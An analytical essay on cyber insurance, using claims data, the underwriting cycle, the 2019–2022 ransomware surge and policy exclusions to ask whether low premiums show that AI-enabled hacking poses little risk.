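Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that in 2000 they would read the year as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting the code, and the US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at around $100 billion. There were few serious failures when the date came, and people have argued for a quarter of a century over whether the repairs were the reason.

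Sceptics concluded that much of the money had been wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin, among others, pointed out that countries which had done much less to prepare did not suffer noticeably more. This is better evidence than the quiet new year alone, because it compares countries that prepared more with countries that prepared less. Defenders of the repairs reply that the less prepared countries relied less on computers, and that much of their software came from foreign suppliers who had already corrected it. If so, those countries benefited from other people's spending, and their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had spent anything.

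In December 1999, an insurer could have charged very little for cover against Y2K failures, and that would have matched the risk. The price would not have settled the argument between Quiggin and his critics, because both sides agree that few systems failed after the repairs.

The year-2000 problem had a known date and nobody was trying to make it worse, so a corrected program stayed correct. But hackers look for another way in when a company closes one, so the manufacturer has to pay for its defences every year.

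### What the claims show

S&P Global gives four reasons why cyber insurers stayed profitable while rates fell, and three of them concern defence. AI tools detect attacks sooner and so limit the damage, insurers insist on strong security, and customers have invested in security and recovery, often with their insurers' help. S&P does not estimate how much each contributed. It thinks a gradual recovery in rates is more likely than a sharp correction after heavy losses.

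Its other reason is that insurers have been dropping, repricing or restricting cover where they lose money. This can reduce claims without making anyone safer. Suppose an insurer has 900 customers with a 1% chance of a claim and 100 with an 11% chance, for an average of 2%. If it stops selling to the 100, its average falls to 1%, although hackers are breaking into as many companies as before. Many companies already have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, estimates that only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses are covered, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026).

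Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) describes 2025 claims at Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. The share of customers making a claim rose 3%, but the average claim fell 19% to $116,000, which Coalition credited to better security and faster responses. Together, these changes cut the cost of claims per policy by about 17%. This pattern is consistent with successful self-insurance in Ehrlich and Becker's sense.

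The insurer Chubb saw the opposite among its largest American customers, those with at least $1 billion in revenue. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows that their claims fell 34%, from 15.2 per 100 policies in 2024 to 9.9 in 2025, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Multiplying the two gives the cost of claims per policy, which rose 31%, from about $336,000 to $441,000.

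Better defences may explain part of the fall in the number of claims. Chubb credits them with an earlier and larger fall, from 26 claims per 100 large-company policies in 2020 to 9 in 2022. But 2024 was an unusually bad year, and the 2025 figure was slightly higher than the 9.4 of 2023. A few very large losses can also greatly change the average claim size.

Chubb attributes the rise in the average claim to the cost of interrupted business and of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Some of these lawsuits involve no hacker, so the 31% rise is not a measure of hacking. In one of Chubb's examples, law firms sent a company thousands of demands because its website had been passing data about visitors to third parties. Settling cost about $6.5 million. Still, the expected claims of Chubb's large customers went up, while a broker at Marsh told S&P Global that American cyber prices were close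 to flat in early 2026. Better defence cannot explain those flat prices, and insurers were accepting thinner margins, at least on Chubb's large customers.

Another of Chubb's cases shows how a defence can work and still leave a large claim. Security software largely prevented hackers from locking a smaller company's files, but they still copied the health records and Social Security numbers of more than 4 million people. Chubb paid $4.7 million, about half of it for notifying the victims.

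It is less clear whether insurers themselves deserve credit for better security. They now commonly ask customers for two-step logins, software that watches for intruders, secure backups and prompt software updates. For *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed earlier studies of policies and application forms. They found that insurers rarely made security measures a condition of cover and gave only modest discounts for them. One underwriter said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs".

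A 10% discount would save the manufacturer $20,000 a year, too little to justify spending $120,000 on defences. If the insurer could verify that the defences worked, it could offer a premium $210,000 lower than the manufacturer would otherwise pay, which would more than cover their cost. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage self-protection when the premium falls as protection improves. Insurers that cannot tell good protection from bad have to keep their discounts small.

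All the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed agreed that insurers reduce losses by supplying lawyers and technicians after an attack. This fits Coalition's figures, in which claims became cheaper but no less frequent. Woods and Moore's evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, before ransomware losses pushed insurers to ask harder questions, so it probably understates what insurers now demand.

Insurers still have difficulty checking customers' answers. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that underwriting has become more sophisticated and that security chiefs use insurers' questions to win support from their boards. But it argues that underwriting still depends on what customers say about themselves, and that insurers have not used the claims process to hold customers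 to those statements. The think tank wants a government reinsurance programme, which gives it a reason to stress the market's failings, but Schwarcz and Wolff describe much the same problem. Some insurers have begun to check customers' security themselves. Tom Draper of Coalition told S&P Global that if attackers use advanced tools to scan companies for flaws, insurers need to do the same when they choose customers.

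Massacci and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that insurance improves security. In their model, companies choose how much to spend on defence, and hackers decide whether attacking is worth the effort. An insured company has less to lose, so it spends less, and its weaker defences attract more hackers. The model assumes everyone is fully informed and leaves out the help insurers provide after an attack. In practice, a company bears its retention and any loss above its limit, which gives it a reason to keep spending. Woods and Moore argue that companies gain more from good security than their insurers do, so a sensible company would buy worthwhile protection even without a discount. Defence could therefore be holding premiums down even if insurers have done little to encourage it.

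### If defence keeps working, and if it stops

Much of this supports Witkin's argument. If defenders keep up with attackers, insured losses may stay small for years, and low premiums will have predicted them correctly. Anyone who forecast a wave of ruinous claims will then have been wrong, whatever hackers could have done to undefended companies. Christopher Burgess, a cyber underwriter at the insurer Markel, told S&P Global in June 2026 that insurers had not yet seen much sign of AI agents causing mass claims. This is consistent with defence working, but also with the attacks not having begun.

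The premium doesn't include what a company spends to keep its losses small. In the example, the manufacturer saves $10,000 on its insurance and spends $120,000 on new defences. Some of the burden also falls on people who buy no insurance, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software and spend time sorting through reports of flaws. An economist estimating the damage from AI hacking would have to count their time as well as the insurance claims.

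The premium also doesn't show how much depends on the defences. If the manufacturer's new defences stopped working, its expected loss would return to $300,000, three times what it was before AI. A small drop in the defences' effectiveness also matters more when the threat is larger. If the threat has grown tenfold and defences stop 90% of it, a drop to 80% doubles the expected loss.

A company may drop its defences because they have worked. A finance director who sees no attacks and a falling premium may decide that the threat was exaggerated and cancel the new defences. The manufacturer would then save $120,000 a year but add $210,000 to its expected losses, and the insurer might not find out until the next renewal.

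## Competition, capital and the delay between losses and rates

Insurers also cut rates when they have spare capital. An insurer has to hold capital in proportion to the cover it sells, so that it can pay claims in a bad year. After several good years, insurers hold more than they need to back the cover customers want, and they lower prices to sell more. After a bad year they hold too little, and prices jump. This pattern, called the *underwriting cycle*, can change premiums a lot while the threat stays the same.

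### How capital moves rates

Suppose a whole market had the same figures as the insurer in the earlier bankruptcy example, with 1,000 policies like the manufacturer's, $200 million in premiums and $500 million in capital. Suppose also that regulators required $500,000 of capital behind each policy. Each year, expected claims are $100,000 a policy and expenses are $60,000. In year 1, bad luck triples the claims.

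| Year | Premium | Policies sold | Claims per policy | Capital at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 1,000 | $300,000 | $340 million |
| 2 | $350,000 | 680 | $100,000 | $469 million |
| 3 | $250,000 | 938 | $100,000 | $554 million |

After year 1, the remaining capital supports only 680 policies, but 1,000 customers want one, so insurers can raise the price until 320 of them decide not to buy. The high premiums of year 2 rebuild most of the capital. By the end of year 3, the market has enough for 1,107 policies, and insurers have to compete for the 1,000 customers again. The premium rose by 75% and then started to fall, although expected claims never changed.

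Insurers could avoid a shortage of capital by raising more straight after the losses, but they mostly don't. The economists Anne Gron and Ralph Winter each explained why in 1994, in versions of the *capacity-constraint* theory. Outside investors cannot tell how many claims are still to come, so they will pay only a low price for new shares, and rebuilding capital out of profits is cheaper. Gron found that American insurers' margins did widen after their capital fell. Winter's data fit the theory less well in the mid-1980s, when the price of liability insurance soared although American insurers' capital was not especially low. Winter suspected this was because the figures left out reinsurers' capital.

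Reinsurers matter even more in cyber insurance. Cyber policies bring in only about 1% of American insurers' premiums, according to the rating agency Fitch, cited in Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). A bad cyber year therefore has little effect on a large insurer's total capital. But insurers pass on much of the risk. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* cites estimates that reinsurers took 50% to 65% of the world's cyber premiums in 2022, and that the five largest handle about 62% of the reinsurance. If two or three of them pulled back, cover would shrink worldwide.

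Reinsurers' capital also depends on losses from natural disasters, so a year with few damaging hurricanes can make cyber insurance cheaper. Hemenway quotes John Donnelly of Marsh, who credits a mild American hurricane season with helping to sustain competition across much of the commercial market in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the least worried insurers set the price

Insurers disagree about the risk, and a customer who collects ten quotes for the same cover will usually take the lowest. Suppose ten insurers' estimates of the manufacturer's expected claims average the correct figure, $100,000, but typically miss it by $20,000 either way. Each insurer adds $100,000 for expenses, uncertainty and capital. The average quote is then $200,000, but the lowest is $169,000 on average, so the winning insurer has usually underestimated the risk. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Three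 oil company engineers described it in 1971, after noticing that companies that won auctions for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico tended to earn poor returns.

An insurer that understands the winner's curse adds a margin to its quotes, and a larger one when it has many rivals or little data. Newcomers are more likely to leave this margin out. Fitch warns of "naive capacity", meaning new insurers that compete aggressively without enough claims history or expertise.

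Worried insurers have little influence on premiums. Unlike investors who think a share is overpriced, they cannot bet against the price. They can only turn business away, or keep selling and pass more of the risk to a reinsurer that is still optimistic. Vanessa Leemans of the insurer AXA XL told Dyson (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that "we do decline risk when we feel like it's not an adequate price". The customer can then buy elsewhere, and a rate index records the cheaper policy. If seven of the ten insurers read about Mythos and tripled their estimates, the other three would keep competing, and the lowest of their quotes would average $183,000, raising the premium by only 8%.

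The optimists' influence on the price depends on how much cover they can sell. Suppose each of the ten insurers has enough capital to cover a fifth of the customers. Covering everyone then takes five insurers, so the price must be high enough for the fifth most optimistic, about $198,000. If capital grows until each insurer can cover half the customers, two are enough, and the price falls 9% to about $180,000 without any new information about hackers. When losses use up capital, the price rises because customers also need cover from less optimistic insurers.

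### The ransomware surge of 2019 to 2022

Ransomware is the best test of how quickly cyber rates follow losses. ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Cyber Insurers Saw 10% Loss Ratio Increase Due to Ransomware* describes an Aon analysis in which attacks were already raising American insurers' losses in 2019, especially on small businesses. In Britain, Marsh's clients apparently made 56 claims in the last quarter of 2019, compared with between 24 and 32 in each of the previous three quarters, according to Marsh's *UK cyber insurance H1 2022 trends*. The average American claim then rose from $48,709 in 2019 to $74,354 in 2020, according to Aon's figures in *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020*.

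| Year | US loss ratio | US premium per policy | Change in US rates from a year earlier, by quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% | $680 | Below 11% in every quarter |
| 2020 | 68% | $690 | Below 11%, below 11%, 11%, 17% |
| 2021 | About 66% | $1,280 | 35%, 56%, 96%, 130% |
| 2022 | About 45% | $1,850 | 110%, about 60%, 48%, 28% |

The loss ratios come from the rating agency AM Best. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021) reports those for 2019 and 2020. Those for 2021 and 2022 follow from AM Best's *Best’s Market Segment Report*, which says that in 2022 the ratio fell 23 points to 43% for stand-alone cyber policies and 18 points to 48% for cover sold within other policies. The premiums per policy are American insurers' total premiums divided by the number of policies, both from NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market*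 (2024). The rate changes are mostly Marsh's. The figures for early 2021 are from BRT News' *Global Commercial Insurance Prices Up 15% In Q2*, and the 110% is from Brink News' *Global Insurance Pricing Increases in First Quarter 2022*. The 60% is from Marlin's statement to the US Department of Labor (2022).

US rates first rose noticeably in the third quarter of 2020, three quarters after the jump in British claims. The 11% rise was the largest since 2016, according to Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index Q3 2020*. The increases peaked at 130% in the fourth quarter of 2021, eight quarters after the jump, according to Marsh's *Global insurance markets*. Rates then kept rising, but more slowly. Worldwide, they were highest in the middle of 2022, about ten quarters after the jump, according to the broker Howden, which NAIC cites.

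Rates lagged losses partly because a customer's price changes only at renewal. An insurer that doubled its prices on 1 January would still have customers on the old price in December. Settlements from 2020 and earlier also carried over into early 2021, according to S&P Global (2022). Loss ratios among the 20 largest insurers ranged from 24.6% to 114.1% in 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2021), so some had much more reason to raise prices than others. Even so, premiums per policy rose 85% in 2021 and another 45% in 2022, faster than they would have if actuaries had relied on a three-year average of claims.

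AM Best's Christopher Graham has said that the surge "led to an immediate increase in pricing" (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*). That is fair if the comparison is with published statistics. US rates were already 68% higher than a year before when AM Best reported the 2020 loss ratio in June 2021, so someone watching rates learned about the surge before someone waiting for the annual figures. But in the middle of 2020, rates would have misled an observer. Claims had been climbing for two or three quarters, and no rate increase had yet reached 11%. Someone using Witkin's argument then would have concluded that ransomware was a modest problem, shortly before insurers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, doubled and tripled many customers' premiums.

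The episode fits the capacity theory in several ways. Insurers sold less as prices rose, and the number of US policies fell 6.8% in 2021. Marsh's *Global Insurance Prices* (2021) reports that many insurers had cut the most they would cover for one customer to $10 million by the end of 2020. By the middle of 2021 the limit was often $5 million, and Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index Q2 2021* noted that some insurers had stopped selling cyber cover altogether. Customers who had made no claims also paid far more. In Janofsky's *After a sharp rise, cyber insurance rates show signs of stabilizing* (2022), Marsh's Meredith Schnur described "triple-digit increases across the board, regardless of loss history".

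Stand-alone cyber insurance probably lost money overall in 2020 and 2021, according to the insurer Tokio Marine HCC (2023). The loss ratio then dropped from about 66% to 45% in one year, which suggests that rates had risen more than claims required. A shortage of capital could explain this, but so could a mistaken forecast. AM Best notes that ransomware attacks decreased in 2022, so insurers may have set rates for more attacks than occurred.

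### Three years of falling rates

High prices and fewer claims brought capital back. Sam Tashima, who chairs the American Academy of Actuaries' cyber committee, attributes the competition since 2022 to favourable loss ratios that attracted new money. The number of US insurers selling cyber cover hardly changed, but smaller ones expanded, and the five largest insurers' share of premiums fell from 48% in 2020 to 30% in 2024. Marsh's worldwide cyber price index rose 11% in the first quarter of 2023 and 1% in the second, then fell 2% and 3% in the next two quarters, then 6% in the first quarter of 2024. Some underwriters told S&P Global at the time that the cuts were premature because nobody had evidence of a lasting fall in claims.

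Two companies on NAIC's lists of the largest insurers expanded in 2023 and then had high loss ratios in 2024. Starr, which was unranked for 2022, reported $260 million of cyber premiums and a loss ratio of 0% in 2023, but its loss ratio was 96% in 2024. Berkshire Hathaway rose from twelfth place to sixth in 2023, then had a loss ratio of 86% in 2024 and cut its cyber premiums by 35%. The winner's curse would produce results like these, but so could a few unlucky claims. CNA's loss ratio more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 36% to 75%, even though it barely grew.

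Estimates of how far cyber rates fell in 2025 vary. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Fall 4% in Q3 2025* reports that Marsh's worldwide cyber index was down 6% in the third quarter. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that it was down 7% worldwide in the fourth quarter, but only 3% in the United States. Lockton's figure for the whole year was the 11% fall in premiums mentioned earlier. Insurance Journal reports Swiss Re's estimates that rates fell 13% in 2025 and have fallen about 5% so far in 2026.

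The difference probably arises because the firms have different customers. Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline* (2026) notes that Marsh's index leans towards larger accounts. Discounts vary widely even among Marsh's own clients. In Britain in early 2026 the average cut was 7%, but companies with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion got 19%. Marsh's Serena France-Hayhurst called it "a bit of a bloodbath". Discounting had continued despite several large attacks in 2025, partly because some victims, such as Jaguar Land Rover, had no cyber insurance.

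In the third quarter of 2026, Marsh's index fell another 4% worldwide, its thirteenth fall in a row. US rates were flat, ending their run of falls. Insurers negotiated most of these renewals after the Mythos announcement, so this quarter is a better test of their reaction than the second. However, US rates had been levelling off before Mythos. They fell 3% in the last quarter of 2025, were close to flat in the first quarter of 2026 and fell 2% in the second.

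Cyber rates have also stopped falling faster than other rates. At the end of 2025 they were down 7%, while commercial insurance rates as a whole were down 4%. By the third quarter of 2026 cyber rates were down 4% and commercial rates overall were down 5%. If plentiful capital is lowering rates everywhere, something has been holding cyber rates up by comparison, possibly worry about AI or thinner margins. A 10% drop in property rates also accounts for part of the overall fall.

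Losses grew over the same period, on most measures. Lockton counted 20% more incidents, and Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cyber-related losses to the FBI in 2025, up from about $16 billion in 2024. The number of reports rose from 859,532 to more than a million. The FBI's total includes frauds against private individuals, so it is a poor guide to insured losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick employees into sending them money, made up only $2.77 billion of the 2024 total. American insurers' loss ratio is more relevant. It rose from 41.6% in 2023, according to Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*, to 48.7% in 2024 and 53.0% in 2025.

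Reports differ on how much American customers spent on cyber insurance in 2025. Fitch found that total premiums rose nearly 11% and the number of policies rose 34%. AM Best found that premiums rose about 6%, from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) attributes slower growth worldwide to a decline in US premiums.

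Much of the confusion comes from Beazley, a large cyber insurer that moved a block of policies from an offshore company to an American one. The usual US total counts only American companies, so the existing policies entered it as if they were new. Without the move, premiums were roughly flat, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The reported decline may come from a total that includes offshore insurers. That total had already dropped from $9.8 billion in 2023 to $9.1 billion in 2024. About five points of Fitch's growth remain unexplained.

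Fitch's 34% increase in policies implies that the average premium per policy fell 17%, far more than Marsh's US rates did. Many of the new policies were therefore probably small additions to other business insurance rather than full cover. In 2024 such additions made up 55% of all cyber policies but only 4% of the premiums.

### Overshoot or lag

One explanation for the falling rates is that insurers raised them too much in response to ransomware and have since been reversing the excess. A company that paid $100,000 in the last quarter of 2019 and renewed each year at the average change in Marsh's US figures would have paid $117,000 in 2020, $269,000 in 2021 and $344,000 in 2022. After cuts of 5% in 2024 and 3% in 2025, it would still have paid about $317,000 at the end of 2025. France-Hayhurst also says prices remain above their pre-2019 levels. The loss ratio stayed below 50% in 2024, and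 Howden found that combined ratios had averaged 70% worldwide. On these numbers, insurers could cut rates for three years and still make money.

But claims also grew, from roughly $300 per US policy in 2019 to $790 in 2024, if we multiply the loss ratio by the average premium. Rates well above those of 2019 are therefore expected, and they do not show that any excess is left. The loss ratio was 49% in 2024, higher than the 45% of 2019, so most of the overshoot had gone by then.

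Estimates of whether the danger to insured companies has grown since 2023 depend on the rate index used. The loss ratio rose from 41.6% to 53.0% between 2023 and 2025. A 22% fall in rates would account for this rise if claims on the same cover had not changed. Howden estimated that worldwide rates had fallen 22% from their 2022 peak, in which case lower rates explain the whole rise. Marsh's US rates fell by only about 8%, which would mean that claims on the same cover grew by about 17%. Some growth in claims seems likely because Marsh's figure covers the same country as the loss ratio, although part of that growth may come from the broader cover that insurers now offer.

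The other explanation is that rates lag behind the threat, as they did in 2020. In *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*, Snape interviewed Adrien Robinson, an executive at the insurer The Hartford, who thinks cyber rates are "a little disconnected" from the risk. Robinson compared this to the gap between climate science and the pricing of natural disasters. Insurance executives gain when rates rise, so their complaints about low prices deserve some scepticism. But Robinson was not reacting to heavy claims, since The Hartford's cyber loss ratio was only 12% in 2024. The company also sold 6% more cyber insurance in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with doubts about the long run because a policy lasts only a year.

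Recent loss ratios may also turn out to be too low. AM Best expects trouble from third-party claims, which arise when customers or others sue the policyholder. These claims are increasing by 30% and take longer to settle, so insurers may have to raise their loss estimates for 2024 and 2025. But as with Chubb's claims, some of this growth may come from privacy lawsuits that don't involve hacking.

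In 2020 the loss ratio jumped 23 points. This time it has risen 11 points in two years, and Graham points out that prices kept falling as it rose. Insurers have had little reason to raise prices quickly. If expenses take 30% of premiums, as in the manufacturer's case, the average insurer breaks even at a loss ratio of 70%. From a ratio of 53%, claims could grow by about a third before that insurer lost money.

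### Two ways the soft market could end

S&P Global describes two scenarios. In a *gradual rebalancing*, insurers raise rates in controlled steps as claims grow and keep their combined ratios below 100%. In a *delayed correction*, they keep underpricing and profits shrink over the next year or two. They might then lose money for several years before raising premiums sharply, offering less cover and tightening their standards, as cyber insurers did in 2021 and reinsurers did in 2023.

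S&P considers the gradual path more likely because US rates were falling more slowly. Three months after S&P's forecast, Marsh reported that US rates were flat in the third quarter, which supports that view. France-Hayhurst has also noticed fewer new sellers of cyber insurance entering the market than 18 months earlier. Lockton, however, still finds ample capacity among insurers and reinsurers. Its head of cyber told Insurance Times that claims from 2023 and 2024 could make prices volatile again in 2027, though less so than in 2020.

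Under the gradual scenario, rates would rise even if attacks stayed level, because insurers would be restoring their margins. Someone who cites today's falling rates as evidence of safety would have to treat that rise as evidence of danger. Under the delayed scenario, rates would be near their lowest just before the losses came. If AI attacks began to surge in the last quarter of 2026 and insurers reacted as slowly as they did to ransomware, US rates would not show a double-digit increase until the third quarter of 2027, and increases would peak at the end of 2028.

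## What policy wording leaves out, and what it covers without a charge

Cyber insurance premiums reflect only the losses that policies cover, and much of the damage from hacking isn't covered. An insurer can also respond to a growing threat by keeping the premium the same and narrowing coverage at renewal, much as property insurers excluded terrorism after 2001.

### What an insurer pays of a $100 million loss

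Suppose an attack costs a retailer $100 million, and its policy has a retention of $10 million and a limit of $40 million. The insurer pays $40 million and the retailer bears the other $60 million. If the insurer also sees a 30% chance that an exclusion applies and it owes nothing, it expects to pay 0.7 × $40 million, or $28 million, so its price reflects 28% of the loss.

If the retailer has a 2% chance of such an attack each year, the insurer adds $560,000 to its expected claims. If AI doubles the chance to 4%, that amount rises to $1.12 million under the same terms. The insurer can bring it back to $560,000 by changing the terms, for example by adding a *sub-limit*, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss.

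| Change at renewal | Expected payment per attack | Expected claims per year | Premium per $1 million of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28 million | $1,120,000 | Has to rise |
| Limit cut to $20 million | $14 million | $560,000 | Doubles |
| Sub-limit of $20 million for this kind of attack | $14 million | $560,000 | Unchanged |
| Exclusion widened until it has a 65% chance of applying | $14 million | $560,000 | Unchanged |

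If the insurer halves the limit and charges the same premium, the rate doubles, and a broker's index would probably record the change. The last two changes would leave the rate the same, even though an attack had become twice as likely and the retailer could expect half as much from its insurer after one.

Insurers used these methods alongside higher prices after the ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021. Many put sub-limits on ransomware, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. Rate increases in those years therefore understated how much more expensive the same protection had become. In a soft market, rate changes understate how much cheaper it has become. If competition led the retailer's insurer to narrow the exclusion until it had only a 10% chance of applying, the insurer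 would expect to pay $36 million instead of $28 million. At an unchanged premium, that is a hidden price cut of 22%.

### War and state-backed attacks

A customer who makes a claim normally has to show that the policy covers that kind of loss. The insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. A vaguely worded exclusion may therefore save an insurer much less than it expects.

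In June 2017, hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread through companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug maker Merck lost about 40,000 computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion. It claimed on its property policies, which covered all risks except those they listed, but several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

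A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company, even if Russia was behind it. Merck settled with the insurers still contesting the claim in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, so no higher court ruled on the question.

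Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, then required clearer wording. Since March 2023, insurers there have had to exclude war from stand-alone cyber policies, along with state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. The contract must also explain how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Under the Lloyd's model clauses that address this, the insurer still bears the burden of proof, and both sides may rely on any reasonable evidence, such as an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. One model clause keeps cover for computers outside the impaired country, so a company in Merck's position might still have a valid claim.

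Currat and colleagues note that the courts may not yet have tested this wording. Proving who was responsible could also become harder. Investigators have sometimes treated unusual skill as a sign that a government was involved, and that clue will be less reliable if AI gives criminals the same skill.

### Infrastructure, unpatched software and false answers

Cyber policies often exclude failures of shared infrastructure, such as electricity grids and undersea cables. Currat and colleagues explain that insurers typically won't pay for a power cut unless a cyber incident affecting the customer's own systems caused it directly. The insurer has to prove that the loss came from the excluded infrastructure, which is usually easy when a whole city has lost power. According to the European risk managers' association, which the paper cites, these exclusions are among the least understood parts of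 a policy.

A policyholder that loses money because a supplier fails has to show that it bought cover for such losses. This cover is not standard, and it often applies only to suppliers named in the policy. A retailer might name its payment processor, then lose a week's sales because hackers disabled a smaller company the processor depended on. Whether the insurer owed anything would depend on how the policy defined a supplier.

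Some insurers also pay less when a customer has not fixed a known software flaw. A clause in some Chubb policies gives customers 45 days to install a fix after a flaw appears in the US government's public database. After that, Chubb's share of any resulting loss shrinks in steps the longer the customer waits. To use such a clause, an insurer needs evidence of which flaw the attackers exploited, and attackers do not always leave any.

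AI could raise or lower the value of this clause. If attackers exploit a flaw within three days of its publication, the customer is still within the 45 days and the insurer pays in full. But AI is finding flaws far faster than companies can install patches, so more customers will miss the deadline.

An insurer can also refuse a claim because the customer misdescribed its security in its application. In 2022, Travelers asked an Illinois court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used two-step logins, but Travelers alleged that it used them only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for the attack.

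In such cases, the insurer must generally prove that the answer was wrong and that it mattered to its decision to sell the policy. British law allows a partial refusal. If a customer honestly but carelessly gave a wrong answer and paid £80,000 for a policy that should have cost £100,000, the insurer may pay 80% of the claim. Such refusals are probably uncommon, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complained about this.

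For an ordinary break-in at a single company, the chance that an exclusion applies may therefore be well below the 30% in the retailer's example. Most of these clauses matter more in a crisis that affects many companies at once.

### Caps on attacks that hit many customers

Insurers can also cap what they pay after a widespread attack without deciding who caused it. According to Gen Re, the industry's model wording defines a widespread event as one whose trigger affects at least a stated number of computer systems outside the customer's own. The default is five, but insurers can change it. Read literally, this definition would include a fairly ordinary criminal campaign that used one flaw to attack half a dozen companies.

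Gen Re applies such a cap to its example of the corrupted AI coding assistant. A sub-limit of $100,000 per customer for losses from a shared software supplier cuts the largest possible total payout from $8 billion to $400 million. Each customer would then recover at most 5% of its ordinary limit.

The cap also makes the premium depend much less on how likely the insurer thinks the attack is. An insurer that puts the yearly chance at one in a thousand adds $40 to each $15,000 policy, instead of the $800 it would add without the cap. At one in a hundred, it adds $400 instead of $8,000. Two insurers could therefore disagree tenfold about the risk and still quote nearly the same price.

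Reinsurers encourage these caps because the caps limit what reinsurers pay too. According to Gen Re, most cyber reinsurance is a *quota share*, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the insurer's premiums and claims. Many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at around 300% of the premium it received, and few go above 400%. If the insurer in the example passes half of its $150 million in premiums to reinsurers under a 300% cap, the reinsurers receive $75 million and will pay at most $225 million.

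If the corrupted assistant led to $8 billion in claims on top of $50 million of ordinary ones, the reinsurers' half would be just over $4 billion, but they would pay only $225 million. The insurer would owe the rest. With the sub-limit, total claims would be $450 million, and the reinsurers' half would be exactly $225 million. An insurer that wants to stay within its reinsurance has a strong reason to put the sub-limit in its policies, and its customers then bear any losses above the sub-limit.

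### Are insurers tightening terms in 2026?

Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary cyber policies have been getting broader. Marsh, S&P Global and the insurer Markel all say this, so narrower wording does not explain the decline in rates.

Other reports say that insurers are excluding AI from policies. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as apparently preparing to do so. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, thinks insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies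 Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026).

The two sets of reports are mostly about different policies and different dangers. The new exclusions mainly concern harm from a customer's own use of AI, such as a chatbot that libels someone. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for injury, property damage and similar harms caused by generative AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that more than 80% of American property and casualty policies use Verisk's standard forms, but that nobody knows how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Hinton summarises a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND.

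The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies to every use of AI and to what a company tells investors about it. Berkley wrote it for specialty policies such as those that protect directors from lawsuits. To deny a claim under it, an insurer would have to prove that the claim arose from AI.

That burden would be very hard to meet in an ordinary hacking case, where the insurer may never learn whether the attacker used AI. Currat and colleagues found in June 2026 that most cyber policies did not exclude AI risks, and they quote Munich Re's view that the AI risks such policies cover "are manageable".

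*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. The threats range from chatbots that invent facts to attackers who plant hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public material whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or had taken no visible position.

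| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a visible position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No visible position | 969 | – |

These shares are weak evidence about the whole market, because 14 of the 26 entries are products designed to cover AI, many of them from small, new companies. The researchers also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat the first figure as an upper bound.

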